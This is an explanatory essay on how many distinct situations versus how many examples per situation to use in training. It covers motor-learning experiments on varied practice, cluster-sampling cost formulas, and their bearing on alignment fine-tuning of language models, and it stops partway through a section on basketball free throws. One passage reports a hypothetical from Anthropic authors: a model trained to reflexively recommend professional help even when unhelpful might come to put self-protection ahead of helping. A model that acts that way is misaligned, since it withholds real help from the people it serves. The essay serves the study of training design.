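# Breadth versus depth of training situations: what human practice research and machine-learning experiments say about alignment fine-tuning

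## What breadth and depth of training mean

Anyone training a person or a machine with a limited number of examples must decide how many different situations those examples should cover. Suppose a developer wants a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to behave honestly, and can pay for 1,000 examples of honest conduct. The developer could write 1,000 different dilemmas with one example each, which is broad training, or 10 dilemmas with 100 examples each, which is deep training. The two resulting models may act differently in a dilemma that neither set contains, even though both were trained on 1,000 examples of honest behavior.

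Psychologists studied this choice long before language models existed. Schema theory, a 1975 account of how people learn movements, predicted that varied practice would prepare them better for new versions of a skill. Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022) reviewed later work across many fields in *How variability shapes learning and generalization* and found that more variable input tends to make early learning harder and eventual performance more general. According to Raviv in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *The role of variability* (2022), researchers have rediscovered this pattern so often that it has more than ten names. It is a separate and harder question whether the pattern holds when teaching a language model good conduct.

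### Situations and how they differ

A *situation* is a distinct setting that calls for the behavior in question, such as a throwing distance, a type of task or an ethical dilemma. *Breadth* is the number and spread of situations in training. *Depth* is the number of training examples or repetitions per situation.

The definition of breadth includes spread because the number of situations alone can overstate it. Two dilemmas about a doctor who hides a diagnosis, identical except for the patient's name, count as two situations, but the second adds almost no breadth. Experimenters vary both number and spread. Thomas Gorman, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, describes two usual designs. In one, the high-variability group sees more unique cases with fewer repetitions of each, which trades depth for breadth. In the other, both groups see the same number of unique cases, but the high-variability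 group's cases are further apart, which adds breadth without reducing depth.

Raviv and her coauthors distinguish four kinds of variability: the number of different examples, how much the examples differ, the diversity of the surrounding context, and the schedule of practice. *The variation advantage*, a magazine account in Cosmos, illustrates them with tennis, where playing a new opponent on a new court varies the context. A coach can change the schedule without adding new serves, so the schedule is a separate intervention from breadth. Explaining to the learner why a response is right is also separate from breadth. According to Raviv, nobody has directly compared the four kinds, so a finding about one is weak evidence about another.

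It also matters which features vary across situations. A *relevant dimension* is a feature that should change the correct response, and an *irrelevant dimension* is one that should not. For a tennis serve, the distance to the target is relevant and the color of the court arguably is not. For honesty, it matters whether the listener has agreed to hear something untrue, as the reader of a novel has, but not what the listener's name is. A feature can be relevant in one task and irrelevant in another. Color helps to tell lemons from limes, as the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics points out, but not cars from trucks.

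*Transfer* is performance in a situation absent from training. Machine-learning researchers call the much more demanding kind *out of distribution*. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) defines a test as in-distribution when the process that generates its examples is indistinguishable from the one that generated the training examples, and as out of distribution otherwise. A carmaker that collects driving data in a few cities and then sells its self-driving car in many others has an out-of-distribution problem.

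For most purposes, "out of distribution" is more useful as a matter of degree and kind than as a yes-or-no label. A situation is out of distribution to the extent that it differs from the training situations in ways that drawing more of them at random would not produce. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) stresses that researchers have to specify the type and degree of the shift, since no model can generalize to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, and even reasonable shifts are hard to handle all at once. For someone who has practiced throwing from 2 and 6 meters, throwing from 4 meters is a small change, throwing from 12 is a larger one, and throwing a heavier ball is a different kind of change.

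For language models, it is hard even to say which inputs fall outside the training distribution. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the lack of an agreed model of how natural language is distributed. Language models are also trained on so much text that it is hard to find anything truly new to them. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) creates a clear case by training a small model from scratch on children's stories without typos, then giving it stories with typos. Real shifts are less clear-cut, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes among them new tools, new laws and changes in how a model follows instructions. It adds that the distribution changes after release because users adapt their prompts to the model.

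### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. In *pretraining*, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusts those values so that it gets slightly better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The trained model can continue almost any text, including a liar's, because the training text contains many lies.

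Two further methods steer the network toward particular behavior. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer supplies example responses and trains the model to reproduce them. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The scores can come from people. Crowdworkers choose between two of the model's outputs in the version that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has described as the industry standard.

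In supervised fine-tuning, depth is the number of example responses the developer provides for one dilemma. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses itself, so depth is the number of scored attempts at the same dilemma. Adding depth is therefore often easy in reinforcement learning because it mostly takes computing time, whereas someone (or another model) still has to devise each new dilemma and work out what good conduct would be.

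*Alignment fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model, by either method or both, so that it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic reports that it trained Claude Opus 5 this way, aiming to match the values in a document it calls a constitution. The general term for a document that states how a model should behave, and often why, is *model spec*. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) mostly favors judgment over fixed rules, partly because rules often fail to anticipate every situation.

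Training data have the same weakness. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic report on alignment training, that developers cannot list and train on every scenario in which a model might misbehave. Developers have to select some, and their budget limits how many. The researchers ran most of their experiments with supervised fine-tuning because it is faster, and report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. This suggests that the choice of situations can matter under either method.

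### The arithmetic of a fixed budget

Survey statisticians have a standard solution to a closely related problem, called two-stage, or cluster, sampling. A national health survey cannot interview everyone, so its staff first draw a sample of neighborhoods and then interview some people in each. Interviewing more people in the same neighborhood costs less than visiting new ones, but neighbors resemble each other, so each additional interview adds less information.

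Now put situations in place of neighborhoods and training examples in place of interviews. Suppose a learner has to settle on a general level of bluntness for delivering bad news. The right level differs somewhat from one situation to the next; call the variance between situations *t*. Example responses for a single situation also scatter, since their writers differ in judgment; call the variance within situations *s*. If the learner averages over *S* situations with *k* examples each, the variance of its estimate is

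variance = t/S + s/(S × k)

More breadth shrinks both terms, while more depth shrinks only the second. If the total number of examples were the only limit, one example per situation would always be best. With t = 1 and s = 4, the 1,000 examples from the opening give a variance of 0.005 when they cover 1,000 dilemmas and 0.104 when they cover 10. Even unlimited examples of the same 10 dilemmas could not reduce the variance below 0.1.

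The design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the average, also measures the loss. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, give it as roughly 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, t/(t + s). With k = 100 examples per dilemma and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 20.8, so the 1,000 examples estimate the average about as precisely as 48 examples from 48 separate dilemmas would.

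Depth becomes worth buying once a new situation has a price of its own. Let each new situation cost *a* and each example cost *b*. One situation with its examples then costs a + bk, and a budget *B* pays for S = B/(a + bk) of them. Substituting this into the variance gives (t + s/k)(a + bk)/B. The parts that depend on k are tbk, which grows with depth, and sa/k, which shrinks with it. Their sum is smallest where the two are equal:

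best k = √((a/b) × (s/t))

With t = 1, s = 4, a = 9, b = 1 and a budget of 1,500, the best k is √(9 × 4) = 6. Each situation then uses 15 units of the budget, so the budget covers 100 situations.

| Examples per situation (k) | Cost per situation | Situations the budget buys | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 150 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 12 | 125 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 15 | 100 | 0.017 |
| 12 | 21 | about 71 | 0.019 |
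| 100 | 109 | about 14 | 0.076 |

Compared with the optimum, going all the way to breadth doubles the variance, and going far into depth more than quadruples it. Halving or doubling k from its optimal value raises the variance by only about 12 percent, so rough estimates of the costs and variances are good enough. Aliaga and Ren likewise found that most of the surveys they examined were at the optimum or lost a tolerable amount of precision.

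The best k depends on the price ratio and the variance ratio, not on the size of the budget. A developer with a larger budget should therefore add situations and keep the depth of each the same. In Aliaga and Ren's figures, clusters in Cambodia and Togo had nearly the same internal similarity, but opening a cluster cost as much as 10 interviews in Cambodia and 52 in Togo. The best number of women to interview per cluster was 20 in Cambodia and 47 in Togo. The lecture notes *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025) hold prices fixed and change the variances instead. The same budget is best spent on about 8 clusters with 2 elements each when clusters differ sharply from each other, and on about 4 clusters with 17 each when most of the variation lies inside clusters. In medicine, *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* uses the same rule to set the number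 of patients per therapist.

### What the formula assumes

A network does not simply average its examples, as the averaging formula assumes, and direct evidence shows that this changes the best depth. Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues (2021), in *How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?*, trained image classifiers on many small tasks so they could learn a new task from a few images. Their budget counted only labeled images, and adding a task used up none of it beyond the task's own images, so the formula would recommend the minimum depth. With large budgets, accuracy instead peaked at about 7 images per class on one dataset and about 10 on another. Presumably a learner needs more than the minimum number of images to practice adapting to each task. As the formula predicts, the best depth stayed roughly constant as large budgets grew. It also rose when the researchers mislabeled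 a fifth of the images, much as it would with a larger s.

Training a language model may not work like averaging, where one more example moves the estimate a little. Askell and her coauthors believe that training even quite narrow behavior often has broad effects on how Claude understands itself. They give the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. A model that learned to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person might come to put protecting itself ahead of helping. If they are right, a few examples in one situation can change behavior in many others, for better or worse, and neither t nor s captures that.

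The more serious assumption is that the test situations come from the same population as the training situations, as Cioba and colleagues' test tasks did. A model trained on conversations may instead face its hardest choices while running software on its own, as in a honeypot evaluation, a staged test in which a model has an opportunity to do something unethical to reach its goal. Suppose the right average in this new kind of situation differs from the training average by *d*. The expected squared error there is d² plus the variance above. With d = 1, which is only the typical gap between one training situation and the average of them all, the error is 1.017 at the best k and 1.076 at k = 100. Using k = 100 instead of the best k therefore raises the error by about 6 percent, whereas it more than quadrupled the error when the test and training situations came from the same population.

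*Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) reports the same limit in experiments with image classifiers. Error fell with more data as long as the test images lay within the range that the training mixture spanned. When the test images lay far enough outside it, more training data did not necessarily help. A developer can use the formula to work out how many situations to draw from a given population, but *d* depends on which population the developer chooses and on what the model learns from each example.

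## How varied practice helps people transfer a skill

The psychologist Richard Schmidt published schema theory in 1975 to explain how people produce movements they have never made before. He was arguing partly against J. A. Adams's 1971 closed-loop theory, and held that people do not learn specific movements one by one. Someone who has only ever thrown a ball three meters can usually make a fair attempt at four. In Schmidt's view, people must therefore learn something more general from practice than how to throw a ball three meters.

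### Schmidt's rule relating effort to outcome

In Schmidt's theory, a *generalized motor program* holds what a class of movements, such as underhand throws, has in common. Before each throw, the person sets the program's *parameters*, such as the force and duration of the movement. After the throw, the person can pair those parameters with where the ball landed. Over many throws, the person learns a rule from these pairings, called the *schema*, and can use it to work out how much force an unfamiliar distance needs.

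*Richard A. Schmidt*, a University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center teaching page on schema theory, draws the schema as the best-fitting straight line through a scatter of past throws. In this picture, varied practice should help because the slope of a line is hard to estimate from a tight cluster of points.

Some arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Suppose one unit of force carries the ball one meter on average, and each throw has a random error with a standard deviation σ of half a meter. After *n* throws with forces x₁ to xₙ, which average x̄, the line predicts the distance for a new force x₀ with a standard error of

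standard error = σ × √(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

The sum in the denominator of the second fraction measures how widely the practice forces spread. Suppose one person throws 50 times at 2 meters and 50 times at 6 meters, while another throws 100 times at 4 meters. Each person's force varies by about a quarter of a unit around what they intend. For a target at 8 meters, the varied thrower's line is off by about 11 centimeters and the constant thrower's by about 80. For a target at 4 meters, both are off by about 5 centimeters, because both lines are based on 100 throws with an average force of 4.

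In this simple form, the theory predicts that varied practice has a large advantage at new distances and none at the distance where the constant thrower practiced. The best-known experiment on the theory tested people at that practiced distance.

### Kerr and Booth's experiment with children

Kerr and Booth (1978), in *Specific and varied practice of motor skill*, gave 64 children aged 8 and 12 a throwing task that was new to them. Among the 8-year-olds, the constant group practiced only at three feet, in four blocks of four throws. The varied group practiced at two and four feet, apparently with two blocks at each, and never at three. The 12-year-olds followed the same plan, with constant practice at four feet and varied practice at three and five.

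Kerr and Booth measured the children at the beginning and end of a 12-week physical education program. The final test was at three feet for the younger children and four feet for the older ones, so only the constant groups had practiced at the test distance. The groups did not differ at the start, but the varied groups performed significantly better by the end.

It is a striking result, and people often cite it in favor of schema theory, but it goes beyond what the straight-line version predicts. It also comes from a design with several weaknesses:

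- The test distance lay exactly midway between the two varied distances. Kerr and Booth accordingly limited their conclusion to varied practice that encompasses the target task, and the experiment gives no information about longer throws.
- No group practiced only at two feet or only at four. Perhaps practice at the longer distance alone would have helped as much as practice at both.
- The varied groups had to switch distances and the constant groups did not. Switching might help by keeping children attentive, whatever the distances are.
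- If the groups were of equal size, each combination of age and practice had only 16 children.

Later evidence is mixed. The abstract of *Influence of Practice Schedule on Testing Schema Theory Predictions in Adults* calls the results of such experiments consistent in children but equivocal in adults, except in studies where adults practiced the variants in random order. That exception suggests that the benefit of varied practice depends partly on the order of practice, which a later section covers. In *Motor schema theory after 27 years*, Schmidt acknowledged findings that cause difficulties for the theory and called for a new generation of theories to replace it.

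### Transfer from stored examples

Instance-based models offer a rival explanation of transfer without the rule. In these models, people store each experience separately, and a new situation brings back the stored experiences that resemble it, which then guide the response. A typing experiment by Crump and Logan (2010) fits this explanation. People practiced typing words made from a limited set of letters on an unfamiliar keyboard. Afterwards they typed the practiced words fastest, new words made from the same letters more slowly, and words made from other letters slowest.

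Gorman and Goldstone (2022), in *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice*, asked whether similarity of this kind could explain the benefit of varied practice. Their model adds up the similarity between the new case and every stored one:

support = Σ e^(−c × dᵖ)

Here *d* is the distance between a stored case and the new one, and *c* sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A large *c* means experience counts only for very similar cases. The exponent *p* sets the shape of the curve, which is an exponential decay when p = 1 and a bell curve when p = 2.

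Take p = 1 and c = 0.008, which Gorman and Goldstone use in an illustration. A varied thrower has stored one throw from position 400 and one from 800. A constant thrower has stored two throws from 600. Both now throw from 850. The varied thrower's stored throws are 450 and 50 units away, an average of 250, and the constant thrower's are both 250 units away. The average distances are equal, but the support is not:

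varied: e^(−3.6) + e^(−0.4) = 0.03 + 0.67 = 0.70

constant: 2 × e^(−2.0) = 0.27

Nearly all of the varied thrower's support comes from the throw at 800, which happens to be close to the test. The varied thrower hasn't learned a rule. If the test were at 700, the constant thrower would have support of 0.90 and the varied thrower 0.54.

Researchers in the older experiments often tried to make the comparison fair by placing both groups' training at the same average distance from the test. If similarity does not fall in a straight line with distance, matching the averages is not enough, and an apparent benefit of variety may only reflect where the experimenter placed the test relative to the training.

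### Launching a virtual ball

Gorman and Goldstone ran two online experiments in which psychology students at Indiana University used a mouse or trackpad to launch a ball over a barrier toward a target. Their score was the distance between where the ball landed and the target's center.

In the first experiment, Gorman and Goldstone gave each participant 200 training throws. The constant group made all of them from 760 units away from the target. The varied group made 100 from 610 units and 100 from 910, in an irregular order. After every 20 throws, both groups also made a few test throws from all three positions without seeing where the ball went, so the constant group's practice was not perfectly constant. The final test added a new position at 835 units. The analysis included 35 participants from the varied group and 39 from the constant group.

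| Test position | Who had trained there | Average miss, constant group | Average miss, varied group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 610 | varied | 132 | 104 |
| 760 | constant | 207 | 167 |
| 835 | neither | 249 | 197 |
| 910 | varied | 289 | 213 |

The varied group did better at every position, including 760, much as in Kerr and Booth's experiment. The result at 835 is hard to explain by nearby practice alone. Position 835 is 75 units from both 760 and 910, so all 200 of the constant group's training throws came from 75 units away, compared with half of the varied group's. The constant group had therefore practiced more near 835, yet it missed by about a quarter more than the varied group.

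The varied group had other advantages, though. It had practiced at the easiest and hardest test positions, and both positions that were new to it lay between those two. In the second experiment, Gorman and Goldstone therefore compared one varied group, trained at 500 and 800, with six constant groups, one trained at each of 400, 500, 625, 675, 800 and 900. Each participant made 140 training throws and then 30 test throws from each of the six positions. This design included a constant group for each of the varied group's two training positions, a comparison that Kerr and Booth lacked.

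The varied group's average miss was again smaller at every position, by 12 to 17 percent relative to the constant groups combined. The difference was statistically significant overall (p = 0.039) and when the analysis included only positions a participant had not trained on. But the effect was small, with training condition accounting for about 2 percent of the variation in scores between people. Gorman and Goldstone also excluded 98 of the 306 participants for very poor performance or for not engaging with the task, which is a lot for an effect this small.

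The evidence for Kerr and Booth's pattern was weaker this time. The varied group did better than the constant groups at the constant groups' own training positions, which were new to the varied group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Gorman and Goldstone consider the evidence for this pattern much weaker than the evidence that varied practice helps in situations new to everyone.

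### How much of the advantage similarity explains

Gorman and Goldstone compared the throws themselves to find out what similarity could explain. They described each throw by the ball's horizontal and vertical velocity at release. For each test position, they collected every combination of velocities that had hit the target from there. They calculated how similar each participant's training throws were to those successful throws, using the formula above with p = 2 and one value of *c* for everyone.

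People tended to do better at a position when their training throws resembled the right throws for it, and this similarity accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in test performance. But controlling for similarity did not shrink the varied group's advantage. Training condition accounted for 3 percent of the variation with the control and 2 percent without it. At the constant groups' own positions, the varied group's lead became clearly significant with this control. So the varied group's advantage did not come just from practicing throws closer to the ones it later needed.

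Gorman and Goldstone then let *c* differ between the groups. The best-fitting value was 0.00008 for the varied group and 0.00011 for the constant groups. At these values, the similarity between two throws drops to 37 percent when their velocities differ by about 112 units for a varied learner and about 95 for a constant one. Once the model included this modest difference, knowing which group a person belonged to no longer improved the prediction. The researchers argue that varied practice gives people more experience and also teaches them how far to trust it. Someone whose throws keep changing position comes to expect further changes, and applies each stored throw more widely.

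A wider curve can also explain, at least in principle, how a varied thrower could win at the constant thrower's own position. Gorman and Goldstone show this with the stored throws from 400 and 800 against two throws from 600, now with the test at 600. They need one further assumption. A test always differs somewhat from practice, if only because it comes later and in another order, and they represent this as 100 extra units of distance. Keeping c = 0.008 for the constant thrower, their equations give the following support:

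| Extra distance | Varied thrower's c | Support, varied | Support, constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0.002 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The varied thrower wins only in the last row, which includes both assumptions. That row also makes the constant thrower's *c* four times as large as the varied thrower's, but the values fitted to the real participants differ by a factor of about 1.4. With that smaller ratio, the constant thrower would stay well ahead, at 0.90 to 0.35. This is a rough check, because the illustration uses a different curve and spacing from the full model, but it suggests that the fitted widening may be too small to explain Kerr and Booth's result.

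A more basic problem is that the researchers chose a separate value of *c* for each group to match test performance as closely as possible. A model with that freedom can fit a difference between the groups whatever its cause. One possible cause is the order of the test. All participants threw from the different positions in random order, which the varied group had already practiced and the constant groups had not. Gorman and Goldstone reply that the constant groups did about as well at their own positions during the test as at the end of training, so the switching does not seem to have harmed them. The argument most needs independent evidence that the breadth of generalization can change while the training stays the same.

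### Expecting variety

*Anticipated variability increases generalization of predictive learning* (Ram, Grinfeld and Liberman, 2024) reports experiments in which people learned that a particular stimulus predicted an outcome, then judged whether similar stimuli predicted it too. In one experiment, the instructions led some participants to expect more varied stimuli later. Those participants extended what they had learned to a wider range of stimuli.

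Another experiment indirectly changed how much variability people expected, by telling them they would apply their learning either soon or in the more distant future. A separate experiment had confirmed that people expect more variability when they will use their learning later. *When time matters*, a later paper on conditioning, notes that the two groups could tell the stimuli apart equally well at the end of training and that both took the test immediately. Even so, the group that expected to use its knowledge later generalized more widely. The two groups had stored the same kinds of examples, so coverage cannot explain the difference.

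Broader generalization isn't always better, however. Ram and her coauthors describe a trade-off between accuracy and applicability. A learner who expects variety applies a lesson in more of the cases where it holds, but also in more where it doesn't. Generalizing broadly seems to have helped in the launching task because neighboring positions call for similar throws. It would do harm in a task where a small change in the situation reverses the right answer.

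Judging stimuli is also quite different from throwing balls. An older timing experiment by Catalano and Kleiner (1984), which Gorman and Goldstone discuss, is closer to throwing. Participants watched a row of lamps light up in sequence and tried to press a button just as the last one came on. Four constant groups each practiced at a different speed, and a varied group practiced at all four. Every group did worse as the test speed moved further from the speeds it had practiced, but the varied group's performance declined less steeply. Gorman and Goldstone caution that, when the four constant groups are pooled, their training may have been less similar to the test speeds on average, which would produce the same pattern.

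### What "varied" meant in these experiments

Each throwing experiment changed more than one of the four kinds of variability that Raviv and colleagues distinguish. Practicing from two positions instead of one increases both the number of positions and their spread, and it requires switching between them. Gorman and Goldstone's varied group also switched at irregular intervals. The total number of throws stayed the same, so participants using two positions made half as many throws from each.

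Gorman and Goldstone propose that learners might adjust *c* from trial to trial, broadening generalization when a trial differs from the last and narrowing it when the two are the same. If so, the practice schedule could matter a great deal. A person who made 70 throws from one position and then 70 from another would spend nearly the whole session narrowing, despite practicing from the same two positions as someone who alternated.

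The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, in its account of the Raviv review, lists three explanations for why variability helps. Varied input may give learners a more representative picture of the world, including its unusual cases, which fits the idea that their stored examples cover a wider range of situations. It may show them which features matter and which they can ignore. Or it may force them to reconstruct a memory instead of repeating what they just did. This third explanation fits the launching task quite well, since a constant thrower can repeat the previous throw with a small correction, while a varied thrower often has to recall one from several trials ago. However, the launching experiments cannot distinguish this explanation from a change in *c*.

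### When people do learn a rule

These results don't rule out that people learn rules. The launching task didn't require one, because nearby positions need similar throws, so a stored throw is a good starting point. *Learning generalizable visuomotor mappings for de novo skills*, by Velázquez-Vargas, Daw and Taylor, used a task where knowing the rule matters more. Participants used three keys to move a cursor across a grid, and had to discover the fixed direction in which each key moved it. In the first experiment, half of the 32 participants practiced a single route, from one start to one target, and the other half practiced several routes. After 260 training trials, both groups tried new pairs of starts and targets.

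The group that practiced several routes learned more slowly, but both groups reached the same level by the end of training. On the new routes, the single-route group's performance dropped sharply, while the several-route group did about as well as before. This fits with the several-route group having learned what the keys do and the single-route group having mostly learned a sequence of keypresses.

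The researchers checked this by fitting two kinds of learning model. A *model-free* learner stores how well each key has worked at each place on the grid, and can only guess in places it has never visited. A *model-based* learner works out where each key leads and uses that to plan a route. Among the 16 people who had practiced a single route, the purely model-free learner best described eight, and a mixture of the two best described the other eight. Among the 16 who had practiced several routes, the purely model-based learner best described five, the mixture eleven, and the purely model-free learner none.

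The evidence for a learned rule is therefore better here than in the throwing experiments, but it counts only against rote memory. The model-free learner treats every place on the grid as unrelated to its neighbors, whereas in Gorman and Goldstone's model, experience carries over to similar cases. So the comparison doesn't test whether similarity could account for the transfer.

Constant practice may also have done some harm itself. *The role of training variability for model-based and model-free learning*, the published version of the study, reports that errors on new routes came from habitual keypresses somewhat more often in the single-route group, but describes this only as a numerical difference. In another of the study's experiments, participants practised varied routes first and then a single route for a long stretch. They could still handle new routes afterwards, so the long practice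 on one route did not erase what they had learned from the varied ones, at least in a task with only three keys to understand.

Whether people learn a rule or store examples matters most in situations far from anything they practiced. For the thrower who practiced at 2 and 6 meters, the fitted line is off by only about 30 centimeters at 16 meters, provided that the relation between force and distance stays straight that far out. Stored examples help much less at a distance. For throws stored at positions 400 and 800, the support at position 1,600 is below 0.002 with c = 0.008. With the broad setting of c = 0.002, it is still only 0.29, compared with 1.31 at position 850. In the second launching experiment, the test positions outside the varied group's training range were just 100 units beyond it, too close to tell the two accounts apart. Gorman and Goldstone's later experiments on extrapolation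 were a harder test of varied practice.

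## When varied practice fails to help or does harm

Gorman and Goldstone's *Impact of Training Variability on Visuomotor Function Learning and Extrapolation* reports three experiments in which people had to throw a ball at speeds outside the range they had practiced. Varied practice did not improve accuracy at the new speeds in any experiment, and it reduced accuracy in two.

### Throwing at speeds nobody had practiced

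As in the earlier experiments, students launched a virtual ball, but now they tried to make it hit a wall at a speed within a target band, such as 800 to 1,000 units. The score was how far the throw's speed fell outside the band, so a speed inside the band scored zero.

In the first experiment, 156 students made 90 training throws each. The constant group aimed for 800–1,000 every time. The varied group divided its throws among that band and two faster ones, 1,000–1,200 and 1,200–1,400. After each throw, students learned how far above or below the band it was. Everyone then threw without feedback at six bands, including three slower ones that neither group had practiced: 100–300, 350–550 and 600–800.

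The second experiment, with 110 students, swapped the practiced and new bands. The varied group practiced the three slow bands, the constant group practiced only 600–800, and the three fast bands were new. The third, with 195 students, used both arrangements but told students only whether a throw was too hard, too soft or correct.

Adding up the coefficients of the researchers' regression models gives these average misses:

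| Experiment | Trained bands, constant | Trained bands, varied | New bands, constant | New bands, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (new bands slower) | 153 | 192 | 224 | 330 |
| 2 (new bands faster) | 191 | 170 | 229 | 290 |
| 3 (new bands slower) | 289 | 248 | 265 | 278 |
| 3 (new bands faster) | 215 | 137 | 272 | 278 |

On the new bands, the varied group's error was about 47 percent larger than the constant group's in the first experiment and 27 percent larger in the second.

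The third experiment is weaker evidence of harm than the researchers' summary suggests. They write that the varied group again missed by more, particularly on the new bands, but the two groups' estimated misses on those bands are nearly equal. The reliable difference was that the varied group's accuracy fell further between trained and new bands, mainly because its estimated misses on the trained bands were smaller.

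Gorman and Goldstone also measured how well people told the bands apart, using the slope of their throwing speed against the target speed. A slope of 1 means throws follow the target perfectly, and a slope of 0 means people throw the same way whatever the target. In the first experiment, the slope was 0.71 for the constant group and 0.57 for the varied group. In the second, the groups did not clearly differ. In the third, which used coarse feedback, varied practice helped with one of the two arrangements of bands. Among students who trained on the slow bands, the slope was about 0.77 for the varied group and 0.39 for the constant group.

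Two earlier studies that Gorman and Goldstone discuss found neither harm nor benefit. DeLosh, McDaniel and Busemeyer (1997) trained people on 8, 20 or 50 input-output pairs, with the same total number of trials. All three groups did equally well on new inputs, inside and outside the trained range. Van Dam and Ernst (2015) taught people to point to a position that depended on how spiky a shape was. People who trained on five shapes learned more slowly than those who trained on two, and did no better with new shapes.

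### Why fewer throws at each speed can matter

The researchers fitted two models to the throws. The *associative learning model* is a small neural network in which each practiced target becomes linked to a response. A new target activates the links of similar old targets, much as stored examples did in the researchers' 2022 model. After each training throw, the network corrects part of its error. If it corrects 5 percent each time, the share of the original error that remains after *n* throws at one target is

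remaining error = 0.95ⁿ

About 1 percent remains after 90 throws, compared with about 21 percent after 30, the number the varied group made at each speed. This calculation leaves out any learning that carries over between neighboring speeds, but it shows how dividing the same amount of practice among three speeds can leave all three poorly learned.

The associative model can only blend responses it has already learned, so it cannot extrapolate. The *extrapolation-association model* learns in the same way, then adds a simple rule. It finds the practiced target *X₁* nearest to the new target *X*, and a second practiced target *X₂*, and draws a line through the learned responses *m* to both:

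response = m(X₁) + S × (X − X₁), where S = (m(X₁) − m(X₂)) / (X₁ − X₂)

Extending a line far beyond two points magnifies any error in them. If a varied thrower has learned the right speed for the band starting at 800 but throws 100 units too softly for the one starting at 1,000, the slope is 0.5 instead of 1. For the band starting at 100, the line gives 800 − 0.5 × 700 = 450, which is 150 units above the top of the band.

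A constant thrower has practiced only one point, so Gorman and Goldstone assume people already know that a target of zero needs a speed of zero. If this thrower is also 100 units too soft at 800, the line runs from zero at a target of zero to 700 at a target of 800. It gives 87.5 for a target of 100, which misses the band by only 12.5. Zero is less helpful when the new bands are faster, because an error of 100 at 600 grows to 200 at 1,200. The varied group's disadvantage was indeed smaller in the second experiment. But varied throwers could use zero too, and if they did, much of this difference would disappear.

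The extrapolation model fitted people's throws better than the associative model in all three experiments, especially for the constant groups. In the first experiment, its average error on the test throws was 128 for the constant group, compared with 217 for the associative model. For the varied group, the errors were 145 and 170. People can apparently extrapolate from one well-practiced case when they already know something about the shape of the rule. That condition matters, because van Dam and Ernst's spiky shapes had no natural zero, and neither of their groups extrapolated along the true line.

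None of this shows whether the problem was too much variety or too little practice. The constant group made three times as many throws as the varied group at the trained band nearest to the new ones, and the varied group's other two bands were further away. Gorman and Goldstone suggest giving the varied group more trials, so that both groups practice the nearest band equally. That would separate the two explanations, but a trainer with a fixed budget cannot add trials.

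### Four levels of variety

Most experiments compare only constant and varied practice, so they cannot show whether a moderate amount of variety works best. *Applying different levels of practice variability for motor learning*, a 2024 paper in the journal PeerJ, compares four levels of variability. It tests the hypothesis that learning follows an inverted U, with the most learning at a moderate level.

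Participants stood 1.65 meters from a wall, threw a tennis ball underhand at a target and caught the rebound. Those who practiced made 1,280 throws over two weeks. The constant group always aimed at the main target. Three other groups each aimed at 20 targets scattered within 20, 40 or 60 centimeters of it. A fifth group did not practice. Every test used the main target.

| Practice | People | Average miss before (cm) | Average miss one month after (cm) |
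|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 11.5 | 12.6 |
| Main target only | 14 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Within 20 cm | 13 | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| Within 40 cm | 11 | 11.6 | 9.5 |
| Within 60 cm | 15 | 11.8 | 9.4 |

The four practice groups did not differ significantly. The 20-centimeter group improved most, and its lead over the constant group was about 1.6 centimeters, with a standard error of about 0.8 calculated from the reported spread of scores. That lead is suggestive at best, particularly because it is one comparison among several.

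The results are compatible with the paper's title, that more is not better, but they don't show that more is worse. The group with the widest spread did as well as the constant group on the constant group's target. The experiment also had no test at a new target, where schema theory predicts the main benefit of variety, so a wide spread may have prepared people for throws that were never tested.

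In the 20-centimeter group, people whose errors before training tended to carry over from one throw to the next improved more (r = 0.60). The authors take such carryover as a sign that a person explores too little, and suggest that these people gain most from a modest push to vary their throws. The group had only 13 people, and the other three groups showed no such correlation, so this is a hypothesis to test in a larger study.

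### A gain that stays at the foul line

Laboratory practice rarely lasts more than a few weeks, but basketball players spend years practicing the free throw from a line 15 feet from the basket. They usually take it as a *set shot*, with both feet on the floor, and hardly ever practice set shots from anywhere else because a defender could easily block them. Keetch, Schmidt, Lee and Young used this imbalance in experiments published in 2005. *Especial Skills* (Keetch, 2009) describes these experiments in full and adds several more.

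In the first experiment, eight male college players took 50 set shots from each of seven distances between 9 and 21 feet. Success normally falls with distance because longer shots need more force, and greater force is harder to control. The researchers fitted a straight line to each player's success at the other six distances and used it to predict his success at 15 feet, the foul line. The average prediction was 72 percent, but the players made 80.8 percent, about as many as from 9 to 11 feet.

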